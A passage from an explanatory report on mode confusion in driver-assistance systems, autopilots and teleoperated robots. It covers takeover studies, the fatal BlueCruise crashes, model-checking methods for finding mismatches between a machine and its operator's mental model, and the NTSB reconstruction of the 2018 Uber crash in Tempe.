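Three participants were also unsure which mode they were in after the car first requested a takeover from Level 3. The car switched to fully manual driving, but some had expected it to return to Level 2, which they had been using before. A driver with that expectation would think the car was still helping to steer. No participants showed this confusion at later requests, so a little practice may correct it. The study had only 16 participants, so it shows that these errors happen but gives only a rough idea of how often.

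A takeover can also fail because the car does not register it. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) tested a BMW 740d on roads around Düsseldorf. Its Level 3 mode works in motorway queues at up to 60 km/h. In one test, the queue began to move a few seconds after the driver had switched this mode on, and the car signalled him to take over. He was still in his lane and the gap ahead was growing, so he pressed the accelerator to the floor. The car did not respond because he was only touching the wheel lightly. Under the United Nations regulation for these systems, the accelerator can end Level 3 only if the driver is also holding the wheel. The rule presumably prevents an accidental press of the pedal from switching off the automation, but it meant that this driver wrongly thought he controlled the speed. Other test drivers did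 not have this problem because they had no urgent need to accelerate and took hold of the wheel first.

The BMW also has a hands-free Level 2 mode. The researchers concluded from the manual that it would start automatically. In the car, however, the display showed that the mode was ready, and it started when the driver let go of the wheel. Drivers who let go for another reason could therefore start it by accident.

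### Confused or just not looking

A driver who fails to brake for a motorcycle may have thought the car was responsible for watching the road, or may have known it was not but been looking at a phone. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the driver was confused. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* questions the common practice of inferring mode awareness from whether drivers behave suitably for the current mode.

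Automation can fail silently, making a mistake without any warning. In every automated trial of the simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car headed for a collision with a motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants to step in when the car behaved unsafely. A participant who failed to notice the motorcycle could still have known which mode the car was in, so failing to intervene does not necessarily indicate mode confusion.

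Asking drivers is more direct. In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), participants experienced six silent failures in one drive. The simulator paused when they turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way, and they then answered questions about their awareness of the situation, trust in the car and sense of safety. To measure mode confusion itself, de Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025) froze a virtual-reality drive and asked participants which mode they thought the car was in. Van der Ploeg's team considered the results promising but warned that such interruptions may change how people behave. A question about the mode may also prompt a driver to check it.

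During a Tesla drive described in *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, an experimenter asked the driver to turn the automation back on, and the driver replied, "I thought it was on."

Even drivers who are alert and keen to stay in control can mistake the car's mode. In a 2018 road study by Banks and colleagues, which van der Ploeg and colleagues summarise, such drivers often thought a Tesla was in one mode when it was in another. Telling them to pay more attention would probably not help much, because they need to know what to look for and what the modes mean.

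### The BlueCruise crashes

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia at 72 mph, killing two people. Both Fords were in the hands-free BlueCruise mode, and neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered away.

The San Antonio driver knew that BlueCruise was on and told the police so at the scene. According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". But the camera that monitors the driver's eyes showed that in the last five seconds he looked ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, between longer looks at the central screen, which was giving him directions to a charging station.

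The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation display, because he relied too much on the automation and had disengaged from driving. He may have been wrong about what the car's mode could do, though he was not confused about which mode it was in. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's cruise control does not slow the car for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this rule because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles, and braking suddenly for those would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but does not mention the rule. Ford would not expect the car's separate emergency braking system to react to a stationary vehicle at that speed in the dark.

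The driver's statements do not show whether he expected the car to brake for a stopped vehicle. If he did, his false belief may have given him a reason to look away, as the Asiana pilot's did. If he did not, he knowingly took a risk by looking away. The San Antonio crash therefore clearly involved inattention, but it may not have involved mode confusion.

The monitoring system may also have falsely reassured him, because a driver who hears no alert may reasonably conclude that he is watching closely enough. The system alerts drivers who look away from the road for five seconds, but looking back for 0.2 seconds restarts the count. He received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. During the last five seconds, the system gave no alert and classified him as attentive.

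The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about mode confusion. The NTSB attributed it to impairment from alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone. The driver was also going 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The investigators also found that the monitoring system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

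The NTSB criticized the design of BlueCruise. It asked Ford to make the monitoring system detect many short distractions that add up, and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Ford pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. After the NTSB's decision, Shepardson reported that the US road safety regulator had three investigations into BlueCruise pending.

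### Icons, lights, sounds and vibration

Carmakers mainly use dashboard icons to show drivers which functions are on. *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers understanding* tested 45 such displays in an online questionnaire with 1,080 people who had used Level 2 cars. The choice of icons for cruise control and steering assistance had no significant effect on whether people understood if the driver or the car was controlling the speed and the steering. Drivers are likely to understand icons less well on the road, where they have other things to look at. In the driving experiment *Adaptive automation*, people who were changing a CD had difficulty telling from a status bar on the dashboard whether the automation had taken control.

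The Gothenburg study used two displays, both with sounds, and participants made errors with each. They tried to switch on Level 3 when it was unavailable 16 times with one display and three times with the other. Kim and colleagues found nothing in the displays or interviews to explain the difference and attributed the attempts to trial and error. *Mind over Matter*, which appears to describe the same trial, identifies drivers' preconceptions about the automation as a major source of their errors.

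In a 2020 road study by Wilson and colleagues, drivers missed an accidental deactivation even though the car had signalled it with a sound and on the display. They often discovered mode changes from the car's behaviour, for example when it failed to slow down. Airline crews often discover mode changes in much the same way.

The BMW has lights in the rim of its steering wheel, where a driver is more likely to see them. According to the manual, they glow green in the assisted modes, but in the Düsseldorf tests they lit up only for takeover requests, although the researchers had switched the function on. A driver who had read the manual might think the dark rim meant the assistance was off.

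BlueCruise's warnings to inattentive drivers escalate from a message and a chime to a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel. The San Antonio driver's last two alerts were both the mildest kind that includes a chime. He must have looked up briefly each time, because looking up ends the alert, so the warnings worked in a narrow sense. But drivers who keep glancing up never get the stronger warnings, and even a vibration that prompts them to look at the road would not show them which tasks the car is performing.

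An explicit takeover request seems much clearer than an icon. In the 2024 survey by Kim and colleagues, more than 90% of respondents understood that the driver has to steer and control the speed after such a request, but they disagreed about how to take over. When asked to choose all the actions they would use, 73% chose putting their hands on the wheel, 55% pressing the brake and 34% pressing a button. Only 4% chose pressing the accelerator, which is what the BMW driver did.

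The evidence for training is stronger than for any of the displays. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained ones. The survey recommended making the rules for switching between modes consistent across cars. Otherwise, a driver who changes from a Nissan to a Tesla has to unlearn the habit of steering around a pothole and then letting the car resume steering.

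## Finding mode confusion by comparing the machine with the operator's model

Kim and colleagues compared drivers' beliefs with the manuals of nine cars, one action at a time. Some surprises appear only after several actions taken in a particular order, and engineers can search for those before building the machine.

To find mode confusion, an engineer describes the machine as a set of states and transitions. A transition is a rule such as "if cruise control is active and the driver brakes, it switches off". The engineer then describes the operator's mental model in the same way. A computer applies the same inputs to both descriptions and searches for a sequence after which they no longer match.

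This kind of search is called model checking. The program begins at the starting state, tries every possible input, records each new state it reaches, and does the same from there. If it finds a state that breaks a rule the engineer has set, it prints the steps that led there. Otherwise it stops when no new states remain. There are infinitely many possible input sequences, but the search can still cover them all if the number of states is finite, because it never has to explore the same state twice.

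### An autopilot that climbed past its altitude

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) tried the method on a surprise from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet on the panel, which armed altitude capture, the function that makes the aircraft level off at the selected altitude. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level it off. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to select a faster climb. The aircraft flew through 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The captain then intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

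In fact, the capture had armed, but this autopilot disarms the capture as soon as the aircraft starts to level off, because by then the capture is under way. Selecting a different climb rate before that moment only changes how fast the aircraft gets to 5,000 feet, while selecting one afterwards cancels the levelling off and leaves nothing to stop the climb. The only sign on the display was that the label "ALT" disappeared from one window.

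Rushby described the autopilot with two variables. One was the vertical mode, which could be vertical speed, airspeed, levelling off or altitude hold. The other was whether the capture was armed. The pilot could select any of the modes except levelling off, or press a button to arm or disarm the capture. The aircraft could also get near the selected altitude or reach it. The description contained no actual altitudes or speeds.

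The pilot's mental model had a single variable, whether the aircraft would stop at the selected altitude. The button switched this on and off, and reaching the altitude switched it off. Getting near the altitude did not change it. This model agreed with the description of the autopilot as long as the pilot expected the aircraft to stop at the altitude whenever the capture was armed or the autopilot was levelling off, and only then.

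The program took a quarter of a second to find a sequence that broke this rule:

| Event | Vertical mode | Capture armed? | Does the pilot expect the aircraft to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets near the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

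The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and a colleague had already analysed the same case by hand. They suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude. The pilot could then change the climb rate while the aircraft was levelling off, and it would still stop climbing at 5,000 feet.

When Rushby made this change and reran the search, it found that selecting altitude hold now disarmed the capture, which the pilot's model did not include. He changed the design so that altitude hold only suspended the capture. The next search found that if the pilot pressed the capture button during the levelling off, the capture disarmed but the aircraft levelled off anyway, so he made the autopilot ignore the button at that point. The final search covered all seven states the system could reach and found no disagreement.

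That last result depends on what the pilot knows, because the final change altered the pilot's model as well as the autopilot. In the revised description, the pilot knows that the button does nothing while the aircraft is levelling off. A pilot who did not know this could press the button, expect the climb to continue and still be surprised.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's belief at any time. He then added a light that was on whenever the capture was armed, and the pilot's actions no longer had unexpected results, provided that the pilot checked the light before every action. This is a strong assumption, because real pilots miss many of the changes on their mode displays. Rushby did not know how closely his description matched the real autopilot, and offered it as a demonstration of the method.

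### How much the display has to show

Rushby searches for the consequences of a false or incomplete mental model. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a mode error that drivers can make even if they know exactly how the car works.

Degani set the cruise control to 40 mph while driving in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at roughly 60 mph for about 10 miles. The cruise control was still engaged, but nothing in the car showed this, and he forgot about it. At his exit, he took his foot off the accelerator to slow down on the ramp. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control started to hold the speed he had set. He lost control as the car sped into an empty intersection.

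Andre and Degani divide the control of the car's speed into five states:

| State | Who controls the speed |
|---|---|
| Cruise control off | Driver |
| On, with no speed set | Driver |
| On, with a speed stored after the driver has braked | Driver |
| Engaged, with the driver pressing the accelerator to go faster | Driver, until the car slows to the set speed |
| Active | Cruise control |

The cruise control switches are in the same position whether no speed is set or the driver is overriding the set speed. If the driver lifts their foot off the accelerator, the car keeps slowing down in the first case but slows only to the set speed of 40 mph in the second. A driver who knows all the rules still cannot tell which will happen without remembering what they did 10 miles ago, and Andre and Degani argue that drivers should not have to rely on memory for this.

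A display therefore hides too much if two states look the same to the operator but the same action has different results in each, and the difference matters for the task. In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) turned this into a method for finding the least a display can show and still be sufficient.

Their small example is a machine with four states and three buttons, A, B and C. The operator may press any button as long as the machine never enters state 4, which is dangerous. Button C is always safe. Button A is safe in states 2 and 3 but not in state 1, and button B is safe only in state 1. A display that shows only "safe" or "dangerous" gives too little information, because the operator cannot tell whether A or B is allowed. But the display does not need to distinguish state 2 from state 3, since the same buttons are safe in both.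 The method starts with the broadest groups of states and splits a group only where the operator could not otherwise predict a result that matters.

Degani and colleagues also examined an airliner's autopilot, whose behaviour they worked out from flights in a simulator. Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 10,000 feet, starts to level off at 9,600 and has reached 9,800 when the pilot selects a new altitude. If the pilot selects 9,700 feet, the autopilot will capture it, but if the pilot selects 9,500, the aircraft will keep climbing with no limit. The result depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the 9,600 feet at which levelling off began, which no display shows. The manufacturer's training manual gave a different rule, under which any selection below the current altitude cancels the capture. A pilot who had learned that rule would correctly predict the result of selecting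 9,500 feet, but would not expect the autopilot to capture 9,700.

The paper illustrates the problem with a pilot's report. A crew climbing to 27,000 feet had passed 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000 feet while the aircraft was levelling off, and it kept climbing slowly. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. The new target was far below the aircraft, so the rule in the manual gave the correct answer, and the altitude missing from the display does not explain this incident. The crew either did not know the rule or did not apply it, and the display did not show that the climb no longer had a limit.

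Written specifications can be ambiguous too. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) searched the specification of a driving system and found 23 transitions that allowed more than one result. Two manufacturers could follow such a specification and build cars that behave differently. In another check, they found 52 transitions where the system might not make its state clear to the driver.

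### A robot that loses its connection

The same method works on a remotely operated robot. Suppose the robot from the first example, which puts cups on shelves, can be autonomous, paused or in manual control. It starts in the autonomous state. The table lists every transition, and any other input leaves the state unchanged.

| Robot's state | Input | Robot's next state | Next state in the operator's model |
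|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Operator presses "pause" | Paused | Paused |
| Paused | Operator presses "resume" | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Paused | Operator presses "take control" | Manual | Manual |
| Manual | Operator presses "pause" | Paused | Paused |
| Manual | Connection is lost | Autonomous | Manual |

The operator's model lacks the last transition. The shortest sequence that exposes the difference is "pause", then "take control", then a lost connection. The robot goes from autonomous to paused to manual and back to autonomous, while the operator thinks it is still in manual. No shorter sequence works because the machine and the operator's model differ only in the manual state, and the operator needs two inputs to reach it.

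The connection may return two seconds later. By then the robot is carrying the cup back towards a shelf the operator had been steering it away from. The operator may think a video delay caused the first odd movement and push the joystick harder.

A designer could make the robot pause when it loses the connection. The search would still report a disagreement, because the operator would expect manual control while the robot was paused. But a robot that stands still is usually much less dangerous than one that starts moving by itself. The search counts both disagreements as errors, so the designer has to judge which matters more.

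Standing still is not always safe, and real systems do return to autonomy in this way. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a vessel that an operator can take over with a joystick. If the signal is lost during the transition, the vessel returns to fully autonomous control. The operator has to know this rule in advance, because the vessel cannot report a mode change over a broken connection. The operator's console could still detect the loss and warn that the automation has probably taken over.

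### Where the mental model comes from

The search can only find surprises for the mental model that the engineer gives it. Nobody can observe an operator's mental model directly, and these models differ between operators. In the experiment by Sarter and Woods, for example, pilots of the same aircraft had different gaps in their knowledge.

Rushby argued that this matters less than it seems, because the aim is to find bad designs and not to describe any particular pilot. A model that experts find plausible, or one taken from the training manual, is enough to reveal many problems. Engineers can also remove the parts of the manual's model that people rarely use and so tend to forget. This argument works well when the search finds a problem, but when it finds none, an operator with a different misunderstanding may still be surprised.

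Rushby also suggested comparing the mental model that suits one aircraft with another aircraft, to see what pilots need to learn when they switch. Comparing the A320 with the 777 in this way could have exposed the difference that caught out the pilot of Asiana flight 214, if the engineers had included both the A320's low-speed protection and the 777's HOLD mode. Rushby acknowledges that the method does not cover failures of recall or attention.

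The number of states is the other main limit. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995) point out in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* that a complex machine has several components, each with its own modes, so its full state is the combination of all its components' modes. Ten components with four modes each have about a million combinations, and 20 have about a trillion. According to Rushby, programs could routinely search tens of millions of states by listing them one by one, and often far more with methods that handle many states at once.

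Engineers can also reduce the number of states by leaving out detail, as Rushby did when he replaced the altitude with "near" and "reached". His description allowed impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before getting near it, which can produce false alarms. But if the simplified machine allows everything the real one can do, and the search finds no disagreement between it and the operator's mental model, there is none between the real machine and that model either.

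### Checking the software around a learned policy

The search is well suited to the software that switches a robot between autonomy and manual control. Engineers wrote that software, so it has a limited number of states with known meanings, even if a neural network moves the arm.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) applies model checking to an inspection robot that works around radiation. A software layer passes on or blocks the operator's commands, depending on the current hazard mode. The researchers checked that each radiation reading leads to the right speed command and that the software blocks operator commands in the unsafe modes. Above a critical dose, the robot stops until someone recovers it.

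These checks compare the robot with its safety requirements, not with an operator's beliefs, so the robot could pass all of them and still surprise an operator who does not know that it can ignore the joystick. Adding a description of the operator would be a fairly small step, because FDR4, the program used for the checks, belongs to a family of tools that can directly compare such a description with that of the robot.

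Software can also detect bad mode changes while the machine is running. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on NASA drones that warn of dangerous mode changes before they happen, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The researchers proved that the monitors' code matched its specification. The warnings may help an operator who has the wrong mental model, but only for mode changes included in the specification.

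### Looking for states inside a learned policy

A learned policy itself is much harder to search. Its inputs include camera images, and even a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers. An engineer could treat every pattern of numbers inside the network as a state, but there would be far too many to search. The patterns also have no labels, so an engineer can't use them in a rule like Rushby's, which linked the pilot's expectation to "levelling off".

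In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to extract such states from recordings of a robot doing a task. Their method sorts the camera images and robot positions into groups, and a network summarises what has happened so far in each recording. Moments with similar summaries become one state, and the recordings show which states follow which. For the task of inserting a peg into a hole, the result included a transition back to an earlier state, so that the robot could try again after a mistake. The language model GPT then gave the states names such as "Hold", based on typical images.

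This gives the operator something to read, but it has several weaknesses as a guide to what the robot will do. The state names are interpretations added afterwards. Different image-processing networks produced different sets of states for the same task, and Pan and colleagues judge a set by how well the robot performs with it, not by whether a person can use it to predict the robot's behaviour. In a task with Lego bricks, the state after grasping a brick could lead to either of two others. A second neural network, which adjusts the robot's movements, implicitly determined which one came next, so an operator could know the current state without knowing where the brick was going.

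The method can also start from an existing learned policy. In one simulated test, the original policy completed 91% of five-step tasks, and the new controller built from it completed 97%. The two controllers therefore behave differently. The extracted states describe the new controller, so an operator who used them to predict the original policy would sometimes be wrong.

Work on simpler policies has the same difficulty. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts small state machines from networks with memory so that a computer can verify them. Each state machine matches the network's decisions as closely as possible on a sample of situations, but the two may differ in other situations. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) also proves properties of extracted state machines, but the proofs apply to the original networks only under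 additional conditions.

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and tries to read information from its internal activity. A linear probe is a formula that estimates a fact, such as whether the gripper is holding a bowl, from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained probes on a learned policy called OpenVLA. The probes estimated facts such as "the bowl is on the plate" and "the robot should move towards the plate", and a screen showed these estimates to the operator as the robot worked. The probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers of the network.

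The test was easy, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. In all 10 simulated tasks the robot moved a black bowl to a plate, and most of the other objects never moved. They also trained the probes only on successful attempts, with labels from a program that worked out where the robot should go next. In a successful attempt, the robot usually goes where it should. The results therefore do not show whether the probe would reveal the robot's destination when it was about to go to the wrong place, which is when an operator would most need to know.

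In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) did test their probes on failures. They trained the probes to estimate how much of a task remained, and raised an alarm when the robot fell too far behind the usual schedule. On six tasks with a real robot, the alarm scored 0.78 at distinguishing failure from success, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe adds almost no computation and needs no examples of failure for training. For the arm that stopped above the shelf, the alarm might show the operator that the task was running late, but not whether the cup was meant for the shelf or the sink.

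## What the Uber test operator could know in the 2018 Tempe crash

Engineers can use a machine's recordings to work out afterwards which state it was in and which rule it was following, but the person in charge at the time knows much less. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash in enough detail to compare what the software computed with what the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, could have known.

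Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with cameras, radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped in advance. Vasquez sat alone in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the automation, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over if a collision seemed likely. Braking, steering or accelerating would switch the automation off immediately.

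Vasquez was probably not confused about the car's mode, because she had switched on the automation herself 19 minutes before the crash. It is less clear whether she knew what the car would do in that mode if someone walked into its path.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing from left to right where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph.

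| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted for her | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Car comes out of a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | |
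| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 1 | | | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

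Vasquez first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, but the software did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on the object's type. It usually gave a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

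Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it reclassified Herzberg as a bicycle and, with no earlier positions to use, predicted that she would stay where she was. A tenth of a second later it had some new position data, but it also assigned her the goal it assumed for a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road.

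The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and doing so might not have been enough either. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

### Limits on braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent and that the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian. Several rules then kept the car from braking hard.

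Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², which slows a car by about 16 mph every second, and allowed braking to increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. Uber told investigators it was worried that the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software used that second to check the hazard and calculate another path, while the operator could take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the suppression began, so the operator had to notice the hazard without its help.

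After the second was up, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, but did not brake hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the software started the alert and gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was a little over 70 feet away. Braking at its limit of 7 m/s², it would have needed about 87 feet to stop. A second limit, on how quickly braking could build up, meant it would have taken 1.4 seconds just to reach 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, even without the suppression, a car that started braking at 1.2 seconds and obeyed both limits would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph.

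The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. They worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them.

Volvo simulated how its own systems would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before it. The simulated car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation with a real XC90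 and a dummy, the car also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### How early someone had to brake

The NTSB also calculated how much time an attentive driver would have had. The car came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet away and Herzberg had just entered the lane to its left. The police had found that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road, so it needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. The NTSB concluded that a driver who braked fully about 2 seconds before impact would have stopped in time. The software detected the emergency about 0.8 seconds after that, and the alert sounded another second later, far too late for the operator to stop the car.

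The real deadline may have been somewhat later than 2 seconds before impact, because a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. From 44 mph, a car braking at 9 m/s² stops in about 70 feet, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. If the brakes had reached full force instantly, braking 1.1 seconds before impact would have been just enough. Brakes take time to build up force, so the NTSB's figure leaves a reasonable margin. Herzberg was also moving, so slowing the car without stopping it might have given her time to get clear, which is how the car avoided her in Volvo's simulation.

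The alert was too late by either calculation. In 0.2 seconds, the car covered about 12 feet.

An alert at the start of the suppression, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have been better but probably still too late to prevent the collision. An attentive operator who braked fully half a second after the alert would have hit Herzberg at about 25 mph instead of 39. Vasquez took about a second to turn the wheel after she looked up, so the alert would have helped her very little. Volvo's warning at 2.5 seconds might have made a real difference, because with the same delay she would have acted 1.5 seconds before impact.

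A driver watching the road did not need an alert to see Herzberg. The car's video shows her only in the last two seconds, but the camera made the road look darker than it was. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards a colleague who wore similar dark clothes and held a bicycle. The officer could see the colleague from 637 feet away.

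### What Uber told its operators

The NTSB rejected lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash. It found that Vasquez had received training and was "knowledgeable in the operation and functionality" of the system. This weighs against the possible defence that nobody had told her about these limits.

Vasquez, the operator, had spent 152 hours in the car's autonomous mode and had driven the test loop 73 times, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*. Operators also attended a briefing during each shift on the latest tests or software changes. Jonathan Barentine, who oversaw training in Tempe, told Wired that Vasquez took her training so seriously that she seemed stressed. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), she would also go to her manager's desk to report things she had noticed about the cars.

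The operator's training lasted three weeks and covered the system's limitations. On a closed course, trainees practised with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, some of them away from crosswalks. An operator could learn from this that people cross in unexpected places without learning that the software assigned no crossing goal to people outside crosswalks. The NTSB's reports do not show whether Uber told operators about that rule, the one-second suppression, the missing alert or the lack of hard braking when a collision was unavoidable.

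Some evidence suggests that the training had gaps. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain that some of the car operators seemed poorly trained. After the crash, Uber's internal audit recommended more training to improve operators' knowledge of the vehicle and the self-driving system. Uber's new course covered the limitations of both its own software and Volvo's safety systems. This does not prove that the old course left these limitations out, because a company may improve adequate training after a fatal crash.

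Arizona did not require Uber to explain what it told its operators. Under Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance, a company that submitted a safety plan had to describe how it informed its safety drivers of any limits on the automation.

### The phone and the criminal case

The NTSB had a more direct explanation for why Vasquez did not brake, which was that her phone had distracted her. Video showed that she had placed a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive, and records showed that her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards that spot. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous loop, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

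Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time. The NTSB's inference that she was looking at her phone seems well supported. The camera did not show the phone's position on the console, so the NTSB relied on the direction of her gaze and the streaming records.

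The NTSB named the failure of the operator, Vasquez, to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that 72 uneventful trips around the loop made a loss of vigilance inevitable, so it makes little sense to treat the operator as the cause and Uber as a mere contributor. This argument is about responsibility and does not depend on Vasquez having misunderstood the software.

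In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable for the death (CityLab, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (*The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, Newsday, 2023). The offence was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). Because she pleaded guilty, no trial examined what she had known about the software.

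### Knowing that a limit applies now

If Uber had told Vasquez about every limit and she had been watching the road, she would have had general knowledge that the car might fail to predict the path of someone crossing away from a crosswalk. She still would not have known that the car was failing to predict Herzberg's path at that moment, which is momentary knowledge.

An operator looking at a person crossing away from a crosswalk could not tell whether the car was going to slow down. Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people while the car was driving itself. The software could predict the crossing and respond if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, but not if the classification kept changing. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, and the operator would not have been able to tell from these whether the classification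 was stable. This display hid too much by the test that Andre and Degani applied to cruise control.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. Ideally, the one in the driver's seat would call out obstacles, and the other would check on a laptop whether the software had detected them. When Uber moved to a single operator, the operator lost this way of knowing what the software was detecting. But the check might not have helped in Tempe. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so the second person could have correctly confirmed the detection. That would have falsely reassured the operator unless the laptop also showed that the software had predicted the wrong path.

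Without such a display, an operator can wait to see whether the car slows down, but has little time to do so. If the operator expects the car to brake comfortably, at 3 m/s², it would have to start braking about 3.3 seconds before impact to stop in time from 45 mph. An operator who noticed immediately that it had not started would have 1.3 seconds left to brake before the NTSB's deadline, and one who gave the car another second or two could easily miss that deadline.

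The car's movement could also have misled the operator. The route turned right at the next junction, and the car was starting to slow for the turn. Its speed fell from about 45 to 43 mph before the software detected the emergency, and to 40.5 mph by the end of the suppression. An attentive operator who felt this might have thought the car was slowing for Herzberg.

The car's other alerts may also have misled operators. Earlier in the trip, a sound had warned Vasquez that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The car also gave a warning before it left the mapped area. An operator could reasonably conclude from these alerts that the car would signal when a human needed to take over. There is no evidence that Vasquez believed this, but an operator who did would have had less reason to keep watching the road.

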